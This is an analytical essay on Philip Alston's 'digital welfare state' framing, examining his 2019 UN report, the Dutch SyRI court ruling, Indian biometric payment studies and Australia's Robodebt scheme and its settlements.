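# The "digital welfare state": influence and criticism of Philip Alston's and NYU's framing

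## What Alston's 2019 report claimed and what evidence it used

The "digital welfare state" is a name for social protection that runs increasingly on data and software. Social protection means the public benefits and services that secure a basic standard of living, such as pensions, unemployment payments and food rations. Governments began computerising these systems decades ago, but the phrase became widely used mostly because of Philip Alston, an Australian international lawyer and New York University professor who was the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights from 2014 to 2020. In October 2019 he warned the UN General Assembly, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019; A/74/493), that humankind risked "stumbling, zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia".

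A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on a theme or a country. Rapporteurs can publish reports, write to courts and visit countries whose governments agree, but they cannot order anyone to act. According to Tax Research UK's *Visit by the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty* (2018), a visit usually lasts about two weeks. It follows long preparation with charities, experts and affected people, and includes meetings with officials, legislators and judges.

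Alston wrote the 2019 report in "close collaboration" with Christiaan van Veen, according to its first footnote. Van Veen directed the Digital Welfare State and Human Rights Project at NYU's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, and he advised the Special Rapporteur from 2014 to 2020, according to Melbourne Law School's *Christiaan van Veen*. The same two people worked on both the report and the NYU project, so the project did not take up a UN idea from outside.

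### Where the term came from

On 27 June 2019 Alston and van Veen published an article in the Guardian about the British benefits system. They wrote that the postwar welfare state was giving way to "what we term a 'digital welfare state'", in a passage that the Citizen's Income Trust reproduced. Alston had already used the phrase seven months earlier, at the end of a visit to Britain, though "what we term" reads like a claim to have coined it. His *Statement on Visit to the United Kingdom* (2018) has a section headed "A Digital Welfare State".

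Others used similar phrases. Danish scholars had published *Digitalizing the welfare state* (2017), and *Digital by default?*, Schou and Pors's study of Danish citizen service centres, refers to the "digitalised welfare state". Cardiff University's *Digital welfare in the UK* (2018) records that Alston met researchers at the university's Data Justice Lab during his British visit to discuss "digital welfare". It is unclear whether anyone used the exact phrase before November 2018, but it is safe to say that Alston popularised it. The social policy scholar Minna van Gerven, in *Studying social policy in the digital age*, calls his perhaps the best-known use of the term.

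### The definition and the six uses

Alston defines digital welfare states as countries where digital data and technologies increasingly drive social protection, and where governments use them "to automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". Because the definition includes "surveil" and "punish", accepting it means accepting part of his criticism.

The list of uses that follows is more neutral and starts with identity checks. India's Aadhaar system ties a 12-digit number to fingerprints, an iris scan and a photograph. By 2019 it covered more than 1.2 billion people, who needed it to collect benefits and subsidies. Governments also use software to decide who is eligible for benefits and to calculate and pay them. The report includes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts automatically, in this category. To detect fraud, governments match records from different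 sources. Alston accepts that fraud and error can involve very large sums, but he thinks governments often overstate the problem.

Risk scoring means giving people or households points based on chosen characteristics, to select some for investigation or different treatment. Austria was sorting jobseekers this way to decide how much support its job centres would give them. A Polish court had found a comparable scheme unconstitutional. The sixth use is communication, where web portals replace letters, calls and meetings. Sweden had to reverse one such system in 2018, after faults had probably made up to 15% of its decisions wrong.

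Alston's example involving the most money comes from the Canadian province of Ontario, which automated eligibility decisions in 2014. Its system was built on Cúram, an off-the-shelf IBM package that agencies in Australia, Germany, New Zealand and the United States also used. Citing the province's Auditor-General, Alston reports 1,132 cases of error in eligibility and payment amounts, involving about C$140 million. By late 2015 Ontario had spent C$290 million on the system, about twice that amount.

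C$140 million divided by 1,132 cases is about C$124,000 per case, far more than one household's benefit. Each "case" was therefore probably a fault that affected many payments rather than one wrong payment to one family, though Alston does not explain. He also does not separate overpayments from underpayments, or give the error rate of the system that Ontario replaced. Without that error rate, nobody can tell whether automation made things worse overall. The example is stronger on what happened in the offices, where caseworkers reportedly resorted to subterfuge to get fair results for claimants and found the system's decisions very hard to understand.

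### Software and austerity

Alston's most ambitious claim links digitisation to cuts and restrictions in welfare. He writes that digitisation has often been "accompanied by deep reductions in the overall welfare budget", a narrower pool of recipients, intrusive conditions on benefits and harsher sanctions for people who break those conditions. "Accompanied" is a cautious word, but in the next paragraph he writes that digital technologies have often "facilitated, justified and shielded" such reforms. In the UN press release, which Scoop (2019) carried, Alston went further still, complaining that the real motives are all too often to slash spending, set up surveillance and generate private profit.

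Two trends may coincide, one may contribute to the other, or ministers may have planned for it to do so, and each possibility would need its own evidence. Alston sets out his claim in two paragraphs that have no footnotes.

Britain looks like the model for Alston's account. Universal Credit, which merged six older benefits into one, was the first major British government service to be "digital by default". In the same years, as Alston described in 2018, the government froze benefit rates for people of working age and cut its funding of English local authorities by 49% in real terms. Human Rights Watch also linked Britain's digital programme to austerity, in June 2019. But a government can freeze benefits without using algorithms, and the fact that cuts and digitisation happened together in one country doesn't show that either depended on the other. Van Gerven complains that Alston announces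 the digital welfare state without lingering on its origins or causes. That seems a little unfair, since he explicitly wrote in his 2018 statement that nothing inherent in artificial intelligence threatens human rights, and he does have a cause in mind, which is politics, though he has no test for separating its effects from those of the technology.

### Two kinds of rights

In the more original part of the report, on which rights are at stake, Alston argues that studies of digital technology overwhelmingly concern civil and political rights, such as privacy and a fair trial, rather than economic and social rights, such as health, social security and an adequate standard of living. The Digital Freedom Fund, which hosted one of his consultations, made a similar point in *Digital rights are all human rights, not just civil and political*.

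Alston's report mentions labourers whose fingerprints have worn away after decades of manual work. Even if the state has a sound legal basis for collecting a labourer's fingerprints and keeps them perfectly secure, which would resolve the privacy concerns, she could still be unable to get her pension because the scanner can't read them. Access to that pension is covered by the right to social security in Article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Alston also worries about dignity, because automated systems apply rules rigidly and replace officials who might have excused an appointment missed because of a sick child.

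Social rights can also be used to defend the technology. When India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar in 2018, with some caveats, it weighed social security against privacy. The judges treated getting benefits to the right people as a legitimate aim, and the collection of biometric data as a minimal intrusion on privacy. Alston recounts the ruling but does not dwell on the awkward fact that the right to social security, which he wants to make more prominent, helped to justify a system he criticises.

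### What he asked governments to do

Alston asks governments to regulate the technology rather than abandon it. He says they should give every system a proper legal basis, teach digital skills, help people get equipment and internet access, and design systems with the people who will use them. He also says they should require technology companies by law to respect international human rights standards, because he considers the industry's voluntary ethics codes too open-ended to bind anyone. He wants governments to start by asking how technology could raise poor people's living standards within existing or even larger budgets.

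Alston's easiest demand to check is that there should always be "a genuine, non-digital option". Denmark shows why the word "genuine" matters. The country made a digital mailbox mandatory for official post in 2014 but let people opt out and receive paper. By March 2018, 90.9% of the population had signed up and 9.1% had opted out. But Schou and Pors, who spent about 80 hours watching staff in one service centre, found that the citizens with the most severe difficulties often counted as signed up because they had never opted out, even though they could not use the mailbox.

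### What the evidence can support

The report draws on Alston's official visits to the United States in 2017 and the United Kingdom in 2018, and on two expert meetings in 2019, in Berlin and at Princeton. His public call for contributions brought about 60 submissions from 34 countries, sent by 22 governments and by organisations, academics and individuals. The rest of the evidence comes from published research and press reports.

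Material of this kind is well suited to showing that a harm occurs and how, even without a random sample. In the British benefit calculation, for example, employers send earnings data to the tax authority, which passes it to the benefits department, whose software calculates the monthly payment. If an employer reports late or incorrectly, the payment is wrong. Alston found that the department trusted the computer by default, so claimants often waited weeks for the right amount even when they had a payslip to prove it. The department told him that about 2% of the millions of monthly transactions were incorrect and that 50 civil servants worked on them full time.

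The submissions cannot show how common such harms are across countries, because people answer a call for evidence when they have something to report, and governments describe their own systems favorably. The report does include some rates, mostly British, such as the 11.9 million people (22% of the population) who lacked the essential digital skills for daily life. Those figures measure how many people might struggle, not how many lost money they were entitled to.

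Human Rights Watch (2019) announced that seven rights groups backed Alston's findings. Six of the seven, including Human Rights Watch, had sent submissions that he cites, so their endorsement isn't independent confirmation, although the groups may well be right.

Alston expected critics to call the report one-sided, and he replied in paragraph 78 that the technology has a great many "cheerleaders" and too few people who counsel "sober reflection on the downsides". He had faced a harsher version of this criticism before, when some people dismissed the findings from his short visit to Britain as a "shocking rant". Human Rights Watch's *The UN is Right* (2018) defended his team's work. His reply is a fair reason for writing a critical report. But Alston also promised "a systematic account", and the reply does not help a reader who wants to know whether a given system does more good than harm,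 which would require a comparison group.

### Two tests from India

Such a comparison already existed, and the report does not cite it. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied biometric "Smartcards" in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, which used them to pay wages under a rural public works programme and pensions to poor people who were old, widowed or disabled. Officials had been stealing part of the money, for instance by claiming wages for work that nobody had done. With a card, the recipient put a finger on a reader in the village and collected cash from a local woman the payment company had hired.

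The economists and the state government decided by lottery which subdistricts would get the system first. They compared 112 early subdistricts with 45 late ones, an area of about 19 million people, using household surveys in 2010 and 2012. After two years, only about half of the payments in the early areas went through the cards. The economists still counted everyone in those areas, so their estimates measure the effect of a government's decision to adopt the system, including any delays and failures in carrying it out.

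With the cards, workers collected their pay 5.8 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes on each collection. Household earnings from the works programme rose by 24% with no change in government spending on it, because leakage (money lost before it reached workers) fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%. The cards did not shut people out on average. The share of households with work from the programme rose by 7.1 percentage points from 42%, and pension enrolment stayed the same. Over 90% of the recipients who had used the new system preferred it. Muralidharan and colleagues also found that poorer households did no worse, as households at each point in the distribution did at least as well in the early areas as in the late ones. This compares distributions, not individuals, so some people may still have lost out.

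Spending held steady during the trial, so this large digital reform happened without the budget cuts that Alston associates with digitisation. He wrote that such cuts "often" accompany it, which one state doesn't refute. People without a card still received cash against a paper roster, which is very close to the non-digital option he asks for. Andhra Pradesh was also unusually capable and committed, and VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* cautions that other states may struggle to follow it.

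The same three economists later studied the state of Jharkhand, where the government introduced stricter biometric identity checks into India's largest social protection programme, which supplies subsidised food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) combined a large randomised experiment with natural experiments, which use changes that the researchers did not control. Corruption fell again, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

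Critics who call the 2019 report one-sided are right that it gives no indication that biometric payments could leave poor households clearly better off. But the fear of exclusion was well founded, and on a scale that no collection of submissions could have established. Both states used fingerprint readers, but Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no card, while Jharkhand made the identity requirement stricter. That seems the most likely reason for the different results, though it is a guess, because the programmes also differed in other ways.

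### The NYU project after the report

Van Veen's project continued after Alston left the UN post in 2020. In September of that year it began "Transformer States", a series of public conversations on digital government. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *User-friendly Digital Government?* summarises the first conversation, with Richard Pope, who helped found the British government's digital service. The Center's *Locked In!* recounts the fifth, held in February 2021, about South Africa, where the state had relied on a single private company to pay social grants and had exposed recipients to debt and financial exploitation.

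The project did its own research in Uganda, producing a report on the national digital identity system with the Ugandan groups ISER and Unwanted Witness. *Social rights disrupted*, from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, reports that older people there had missed out on a cash grant because scanners could not capture their fingerprints or because the register had their age wrong, in one man's case by nine years. The Center also ran a strategy meeting on AI regulation and the digital welfare state with Amnesty International's technology arm, which the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis attended. The Center lists "Technology and Human Rights" among its areas of work, but that alone does not establish whether the project is still active under its original name.

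## The Dutch SyRI case and the limits of a human rights claim

Alston and van Veen took their argument to the Hague District Court in the same month as the UN report. The court was hearing a challenge to SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "system risk indication"), which the Dutch government used to pick out people to investigate for benefit, tax and labour fraud. On 5 February 2020 the court struck down the rules behind SyRI, and campaigners hailed the ruling as proof that human rights law can stop a digital welfare system. But the judges based their decision on privacy, rather than on the right to social security or the way officials aimed SyRI at poor districts, which were the points Alston had most wanted to add.

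### How SyRI chose people

Dutch agencies had been matching files for years before parliament gave SyRI a legal basis in 2014. In 2005 a project called Waterproof compared water use with declared living arrangements in 65 municipalities to catch benefit recipients who falsely claimed to live alone.

The Hague District Court's English judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes the later procedure. A project began when two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run one. They could pool up to 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debt, education, pension and benefit records. A foundation replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the records through a risk model. It then decoded the flagged records and sent them to analysts at a government inspectorate,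 who decided which people and companies were worth investigating. The Minister issued a "risk report" on each of them and could keep it in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the people concerned.

The model gave points for each "indicator", or circumstance officials associated with fraud. Only a total above a fixed cut-off produced a "potential hit" for the analysts to look at. The real indicators, points and cut-off were secret. The circumstances in the table below come from examples the government gave to parliament or the court, but all the numbers, including the cut-off of 10, are invented.

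| Circumstance | Points (invented) | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit for a single person, health allowance for a couple | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bank balance that shot up within a year | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Several lock-up garages and newly registered vehicles | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 11 | 9 |

Household A becomes a potential hit and Household B does not. If officials had set the cut-off at 9, both would have been potential hits. Household A may have an innocent explanation, such as an inheritance, and an analyst might notice it. But the family can't offer that explanation because it doesn't know it is under review.

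The State told the court that an indicator's points depended partly on its rarity, with rarer ones scoring higher. Rarity alone is a poor guide to fraud. If 1 in 100 honest households and 1 in 100 dishonest ones rent several garages, renting several garages is not evidence of fraud. The State replied that its inspectors had validated the model and that the indicators had worked in practice, but the judges had no way to check this.

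Van Veen attended the hearing on 29 October 2019 and described it in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019). The State's lawyer defended the secrecy by saying that claimants might leave their taps running if they learned that water use was an indicator, and some of the audience snickered. More damagingly, the lawyer conceded under questioning that agencies usually had no specific evidence of more fraud in the neighbourhoods they selected, and that a high number of people on benefits was reason enough to select them.

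The results of choosing districts this way can seem to justify the choice. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 2% of households cheat in both a poor district and a rich one. Officials who check 1,000 households in the poor district and none in the rich one will find about 20 cheats and conclude that they looked in the right place. However, Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case, cites a June 2019 report in the newspaper de Volkskrant that SyRI had not detected any fraudsters since its introduction.

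### What Alston told the court

The case began before Alston or NYU was involved. A coalition led mainly by privacy groups sued in March 2018, before van Veen had set up his project, and the country's largest trade union joined later that year. Alston contributed an amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case), which he prepared with the NYU project.

Leijten describes the brief in *The Dutch SyRI Case*, a 2020 post on the blog of the International Association of Constitutional Law. Alston linked SyRI to welfare cuts and tougher conditions, as he had in the UN report, then turned to the right to social security. The UN committee that oversees this right says a state may withdraw, reduce or suspend benefits only on reasonable grounds, with due process and under national law. Alston argued that a secret model fed with broad categories of personal data could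 not meet these standards. Since only a small percentage of claimants commit fraud, he wrote, they have a right "not to be singled out for disproportionately intrusive monitoring".

This argument has a gap, because the committee's rule is about taking benefits away and a risk report did not do that. Officials still had to investigate, and they could not impose a penalty based on the report alone. Alston therefore also needed to argue that intrusive monitoring itself burdens the right to social security, even for claimants who lose no money. That is plausible, because people who expect to come under suspicion may not apply, but it is harder to prove than a stopped payment. The brief was suitably careful in places, warning of "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society", as quoted in a note by the American Society of International Law.

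Alston's point about unequal treatment was easier to grasp. Writing for OpenGlobalRights, a human rights website, van Veen recalls that his brief compared SyRI with Dutch systems for detecting tax fraud by people on middle and higher incomes. Those systems met fierce opposition and soon disappeared.

### How the court reached its decision

The court tested the SyRI rules against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life if the interference has a basis in law, has a legitimate aim, and is "necessary in a democratic society", which includes being proportionate. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life but disagreed about whether the State could justify it.

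The State won on the question of SyRI's aim. The claimants said that SyRI had produced no results and that stricter checks on new applications would work better. The judges answered that Article 8 does not require a government to prove in advance that a measure works. They cited uncontested estimates, including €153 million of social security fraud and a further €500 million to €1 billion of welfare fraud, and accepted that there was a "pressing social need" to act. They also agreed with the State that it should use new technology against fraud.

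The claimants called SyRI a dragnet that used deep learning, while the State described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing files. The court could not tell who was right, because the State had deliberately withheld the model and its indicators from both the judges and the public. The court provisionally assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the rules would have allowed it.

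The judges also found that a risk report significantly affected the person it concerned. The report had no legal consequences of its own, but it could stay on file for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally bans fully automated decisions that have such effects. The court did not rule on whether SyRI broke that ban, because it could decide the case without doing so.

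The State lost on the remaining question, whether the aim justified the intrusion. People could not defend themselves against a risk report without knowing the indicators or the method. The inspectorate's human check didn't fix this, because its selection was also secret. The 17 categories of data were so broad that the court found it hard to imagine personal data outside them. Each agency judged whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the whole combination beforehand.

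The court found a risk of discrimination but did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The judges noted that officials had used SyRI only in "problem districts", but said that this was not necessarily disproportionate in itself. They were concerned that a model using so much data could make links based on low income or an immigrant background, and that outsiders could not verify whether the safeguards prevented this.

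The court's order was narrow. It declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, but left in place a separate section of the same law that lets agencies share data to fight fraud. The court refused to order the State to publish the risk models or destroy the data it had collected. It also ruled that the claims of the National Client Participation Council were inadmissible. The council was the only original claimant that existed to represent people who use the benefits agencies.

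### How far the brief mattered

In paragraph 6.92 of the judgment, the court reports that the claimants, supported by the Special Rapporteur and the union, had argued at length that SyRI was discriminatory and stigmatising. In the next paragraph, it accepts the risk of bias and credits the point to the claimants.

In his OpenGlobalRights article, Van Veen writes that the court, referring to the brief, concluded that targeting poor neighbourhoods may lead to unjustified exclusion, discrimination and stigma. The judges did mention exclusion and discrimination, but they were citing the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation. The Council was discussing the analysis of large data sets in general. Stigma appears in the judges' summary of the claimants' case. The brief may well have made the judges take discrimination more seriously, but the judgment shows only that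 they had noticed Alston's support for the claimants.

The brief had no visible effect on the court's treatment of the right to social security, which is unsurprising because the claimants had not asked for a ruling on that right. Their claims covered privacy, fair trial, effective remedies and data protection. Leijten adds that Dutch courts cannot review acts of parliament against the national constitution and generally cannot apply international social rights directly. The court did describe social security as "one of the pillars of Dutch society", but as a reason for fighting fraud. India's Supreme Court had similarly counted social security in favour of Aadhaar.

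Van Veen's claim about publicity is better supported. He describes a surge of media attention in the summer of 2019, after the union campaigned in two poor neighbourhoods of Rotterdam, and another after the brief came out. International groups then wrote about the ruling. Privacy International's *The SyRI case* linked the ruling to Alston's report and called the ruling's consequences hard to overstate, and Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Dutch Court Provides Valuable Precedent for Human Rights* presented it as a model for challenging similar systems elsewhere.

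Some of the praise for the ruling was overstated. Alston called it "one of the first times a court anywhere" had stopped such a system on human rights grounds, according to the UN press release in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). Later accounts called it the first in the world, which is doubtful because Alston himself had cited a Polish ruling against the profiling of jobseekers. The Dutch ruling also came from a district court, so other courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

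### Would a different right have done more?

A government that loses a case about secrecy and weak safeguards can write a new law that fixes both. The judges practically invited this by objecting to the SyRI legislation "in its current form" and saying that using risk profiles to choose whom to inspect is not unlawful as such. Nothing in the ruling stops officials from treating all the benefit claimants in a district as suspects, provided they do it more transparently.

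For this reason, Leijten regrets that the judges and the media treated SyRI as a privacy matter. She welcomes the outcome and accepts that protecting one right often protects others. But she worries that lawyers will keep choosing privacy because privacy claims are easier to win, and that social rights will eventually come to seem less important. There is some sign of this, as even ESCR-Net (2020), an international network devoted to economic and social rights, summarises the case as a decision about privacy.

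A ruling based on the right to social security might not have gone deeper, though. The standards that Leijten takes from the UN committee are reasonable grounds, due process, proportionality and transparency. A government could meet most of these with the same improvements that would satisfy Article 8. Alston's claim that poor people have a right not to be singled out reaches further, but it is at least as much about equality as about social security.

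Van Veen found it "somewhat disappointing" that the court accepted fraud detection as a pressing social need, though he recognised that European human rights law gives governments leeway on such questions. The next year, *Hollow rights victories?*, an essay from the NYU project published by OpenGlobalRights, went much further, arguing that a focus on algorithms is not enough while politicians keep treating poor people and immigrants as suspects and spare wealthier tax evaders the same scrutiny.

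The history of SyRI supports that argument. Municipalities picked the neighbourhoods before any software ran. From 2008 to 2014, Dutch anti-fraud teams carried out 160 joint projects, and only 22 used SyRI or its precursors. The teams could work without SyRI, and the court order that ended its use did not require them to investigate different neighbourhoods.

Other writers are more satisfied with what human rights law achieved. Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020) reads the judgment as affirming that people who need social security have rights and should not be constantly watched as suspects. This reading is generous, since the court endorsed the hunt for fraud, but it fairly reflects what the judgment says about a person's right to keep track of their own data. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken,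 2021), which opens with Alston's definition of the digital welfare state, makes the more technical point that the court read GDPR principles, such as transparency and collecting no more data than necessary, into Article 8. A claimant can therefore use human rights law and data protection law together.

Rachovitsa and Johann (2022), in *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, likewise treat human rights law, data protection and algorithmic accountability as complementary, and call all three invaluable. But they doubt that these frameworks are well suited to addressing the discriminatory effects of algorithms. The judgment supports their doubt, since the court said only that it could not rule out discrimination. Showing that a system discriminates requires comparing how it treats different groups, and the State had refused to disclose the information needed to do that.

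Langford's complaint in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* is about evidence rather than which right to invoke. A human rights lawyer himself, he thinks the label "digital welfare state" can obscure as much as it reveals, because welfare offices controlled and excluded people long before computers. He also warns against cherry-picking failures. The errors in Ontario's benefit software, for instance, were clear in 2015, but he could find little sign of them in the Auditor-General's later reports. He wants critics to compare automated systems with human officials, who are also biased and make mistakes. Nobody made that comparison in the SyRI case. It might have weakened either side's argument, because inspectors who pick addresses on a hunch aren't transparent either, and a model that finds no fraud is no improvement on them.

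### What happened in the Netherlands afterwards

The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. It had already stopped in Rotterdam. According to Privacy First, residents protested there in early 2019, and the mayor then halted the project because he doubted its legal basis.

Within a year, in early 2021, the cabinet resigned over a much larger scandal. The Dutch tax authority had falsely accused tens of thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefit and ordered them to repay sums that sometimes reached six figures. One of its tools was an algorithm that estimated fraud risk and disproportionately flagged parents without Dutch nationality. The same parties and prime minister later returned to office, which is partly why the NYU project's essay called such victories hollow.

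SyRI and the childcare benefits algorithm were separate systems, and the judgment could not have prevented harm that the tax authority began causing well before 2020. But the scandal showed actual harm where the SyRI court had only been able to identify a risk. It also cost families money, so it fits the right to social security far better than SyRI did. Still, the pressure that forced the government to resign came from members of parliament and journalists, not from a human rights judgment.

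The scandals continued. Amnesty, Bits of Freedom and NJCM (2025) list discriminatory risk profiles used by the police, the border police, the student finance agency, the immigration service and other agencies. NJCM was the lead claimant against SyRI. The three organisations cite a 2024 parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), which found that supervision based on risk profiles had fallen more often on certain groups.

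Meanwhile the government had proposed a new law on data-sharing partnerships, which opponents nicknamed "Super-SyRI". It would let public agencies and private parties pool and analyse data to "prevent and combat serious crime". The nickname is a little misleading, because the bill's declared target is not benefit claims. Still, Appelman and colleagues call the bill arguably more invasive than the rules the court had struck down. The Dutch data protection authority also criticised it, according to NJCM's (2022) submission to the UN on the country's human rights record. The Senate nevertheless passed the bill in June 2024, and it took effect in 2025, so the government expanded data pooling even after losing in court over it.

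In 2021 the government announced a compulsory public register of the algorithms public bodies use, and human rights assessments before they adopt new ones. OpenGlobalRights counts these as important wins and attributes them to political pressure. The measures also match what the SyRI judges had found missing, so the ruling may have helped, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the childcare scandal.

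### Uganda and Serbia

The NYU project has since taken its argument to courts in poorer countries. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Advancing Accountability* lists an amicus brief that Alston submitted to the Ugandan High Court in a case about the national digital ID system, and a legal opinion submitted to Serbia's Constitutional Court on a law to automate and digitalise social protection.

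The Ugandan case suits Alston's framing better than SyRI did. The claimants object that the state requires the ID card for health care and for the cash grant to older people. As with the labourer whose fingerprints have worn away, the complaint is about the benefit itself, and the right to social security covers it without the extra step Alston needed in The Hague. The Serbian law falls between the two. Like SyRI, it combines personal data from different state registers, but social workers use the results to decide who keeps a benefit.

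Neither case has yet given the project a second victory after the Dutch one. The Center's list records that the Ugandan court admitted Alston as an amicus, but it shows no final ruling in Uganda or Serbia. Millions of the cards that Uganda's government began issuing in 2014 are due to expire, and the government has been planning, without waiting for a ruling, to upgrade the system and enrol en masse people who never registered, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *MOTH Festival of Ideas & FORGE Gathering 2025*.

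## Robodebt and the dispute over what the term covers

Like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt scheme made people repay money they did not owe. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Critics agree that the scheme was a disaster but disagree about how much software was to blame, and so about whether "digital welfare state" is a good name for what went wrong.

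### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the fortnights they covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13. While claiming, she truthfully reports that she earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore counts A$1,000 of undeclared earnings in every fortnight of her claim. If her benefit was A$600 and the rules cut it by 50 cents for each dollar earned (both figures are invented), she seems to have received A$500 too much each fortnight, which adds up to a false debt of A$6,500.

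The yearly total and the division are both correct. The mistake is treating the average as evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight. Averaging would do little harm to someone with a steady wage, but people often claim benefits because their wages have stopped. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, adds that the government already held data contradicting the assumption of steady incomes.

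The woman could avoid the debt by explaining the discrepancy, which often meant finding documents for work she had done years earlier (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023). If she did not, the department recorded a debt and could take the money from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account. This moved the burden of proof to her from the government, which was claiming the debt.

### From Amato to the 2026 settlement

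Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and on 27 November 2019 Justice Davies made an order in her favour. According to Carney, decisions like the one against her were legally "irrational" because averaging gave officials no evidence that could prove a debt.

Eight days before that order, Katherine Prygodicz and others had started a class action. On 11 June 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the money covered interest and legal costs, and the government also had to stop pursuing certain invalid debts.

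A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, began in August 2022 and reported on 7 July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted the same day in his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry also uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. In September 2024, two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, relied on these documents when they tried to reopen the settlement and add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it.

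In September 2025 the government settled again, agreeing to pay up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, on top of the earlier A$112 million. Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026 and set aside the 2021 orders to allow it. People who had repaid a Robodebt can take a fixed A$1,750. Those who had repaid nothing can take A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss, and people with larger claims can ask for an individual assessment. The judge also allowed claims from a new group, people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had contributed to it. The administrators expect to finish paying by the end of July 2028.

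The company that funded the litigation has gone to the appeals court over the A$35 million the judge awarded it (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September 2026 the government was preparing a law to exempt the compensation from tax and from benefit income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Without the income test exemption, a payout could reduce the recipient's benefits.

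SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the two settlements and all the false debts, but the government had collected only about A$751 million of those debts. Roughly A$1 billion of the reported cost is therefore false debts that people never paid.

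### Where Alston's report comes in

Alston briefly mentions Robodebt twice. In paragraph 23 he lists it among prominent system failures that caused major problems for large numbers of claimants. In paragraph 42 it is his first example of governments neglecting legality, because officials had used automated data-matching to send "vast numbers of debt notices with very high error rates". Both times he cites a 2018 article about "debts without legal proofs" by Terry Carney, a law professor at the University of Sydney, so the legal criticism reached the UN from Australia. Carney now cites Alston too, though in the opening of his 2026 article he does so only in a footnote, for the word "dystopia".

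Australian campaigners quickly used the report. In the Human Rights Law Centre's *UN expert warns Australia, calls robo-debt a 'fiasco'*, one of the group's lawyers cited Alston's warning and accused the government of building a system around "punishment and automation". Alston told Australian television that the scheme was "unduly punitive and unduly harsh", according to SBS News' *UN expert takes aim at Scott Morrison's 'punitive, harsh' approach to welfare*.

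The Amato order followed about six weeks later, but Amato had almost certainly sued months before Alston published anything about Robodebt. Her case was number 611 on the court's list for 2019, and the Prygodicz case, filed on 19 November, was number 1252.

Alston has no visible role in the later official documents either. Beach does not mention him or the "digital welfare state" in his account of the scheme, the officials' conduct or why the settlement was fair. Neither appears in the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Some of those recommendations resemble Alston's, such as letting people deal with the agency online, by phone or in person. In its preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the Commission also agrees with him that politicians exaggerate welfare fraud, which the evidence showed to be minuscule. But anyone who had studied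 Robodebt closely could have reached these conclusions without reading a UN report. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, did link the inquiry to the UN warning. The influence that can be shown in Australia is on campaigning and press coverage.

### Could it have happened on paper?

In the best-known statement of the case against automation, the Royal Commission wrote that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm" Robodebt did (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). Clarke and colleagues divide the process into stages in which the software inferred a person's income, decided that there was a debt and acted on that decision. A caseworker at any of these stages might have noticed that the person had been out of work.

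Another argument is that a department can pursue only so many discrepancies if it has to pay someone to examine each one, and it will probably start with those most likely to be real. Robodebt was meant to save that labour. Carney, using the Royal Commission's figures, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people (more people than in the court's count). Officials probably could not have produced that many by hand. The department had used averaging before, but the Commission found that it had never used it in this way.

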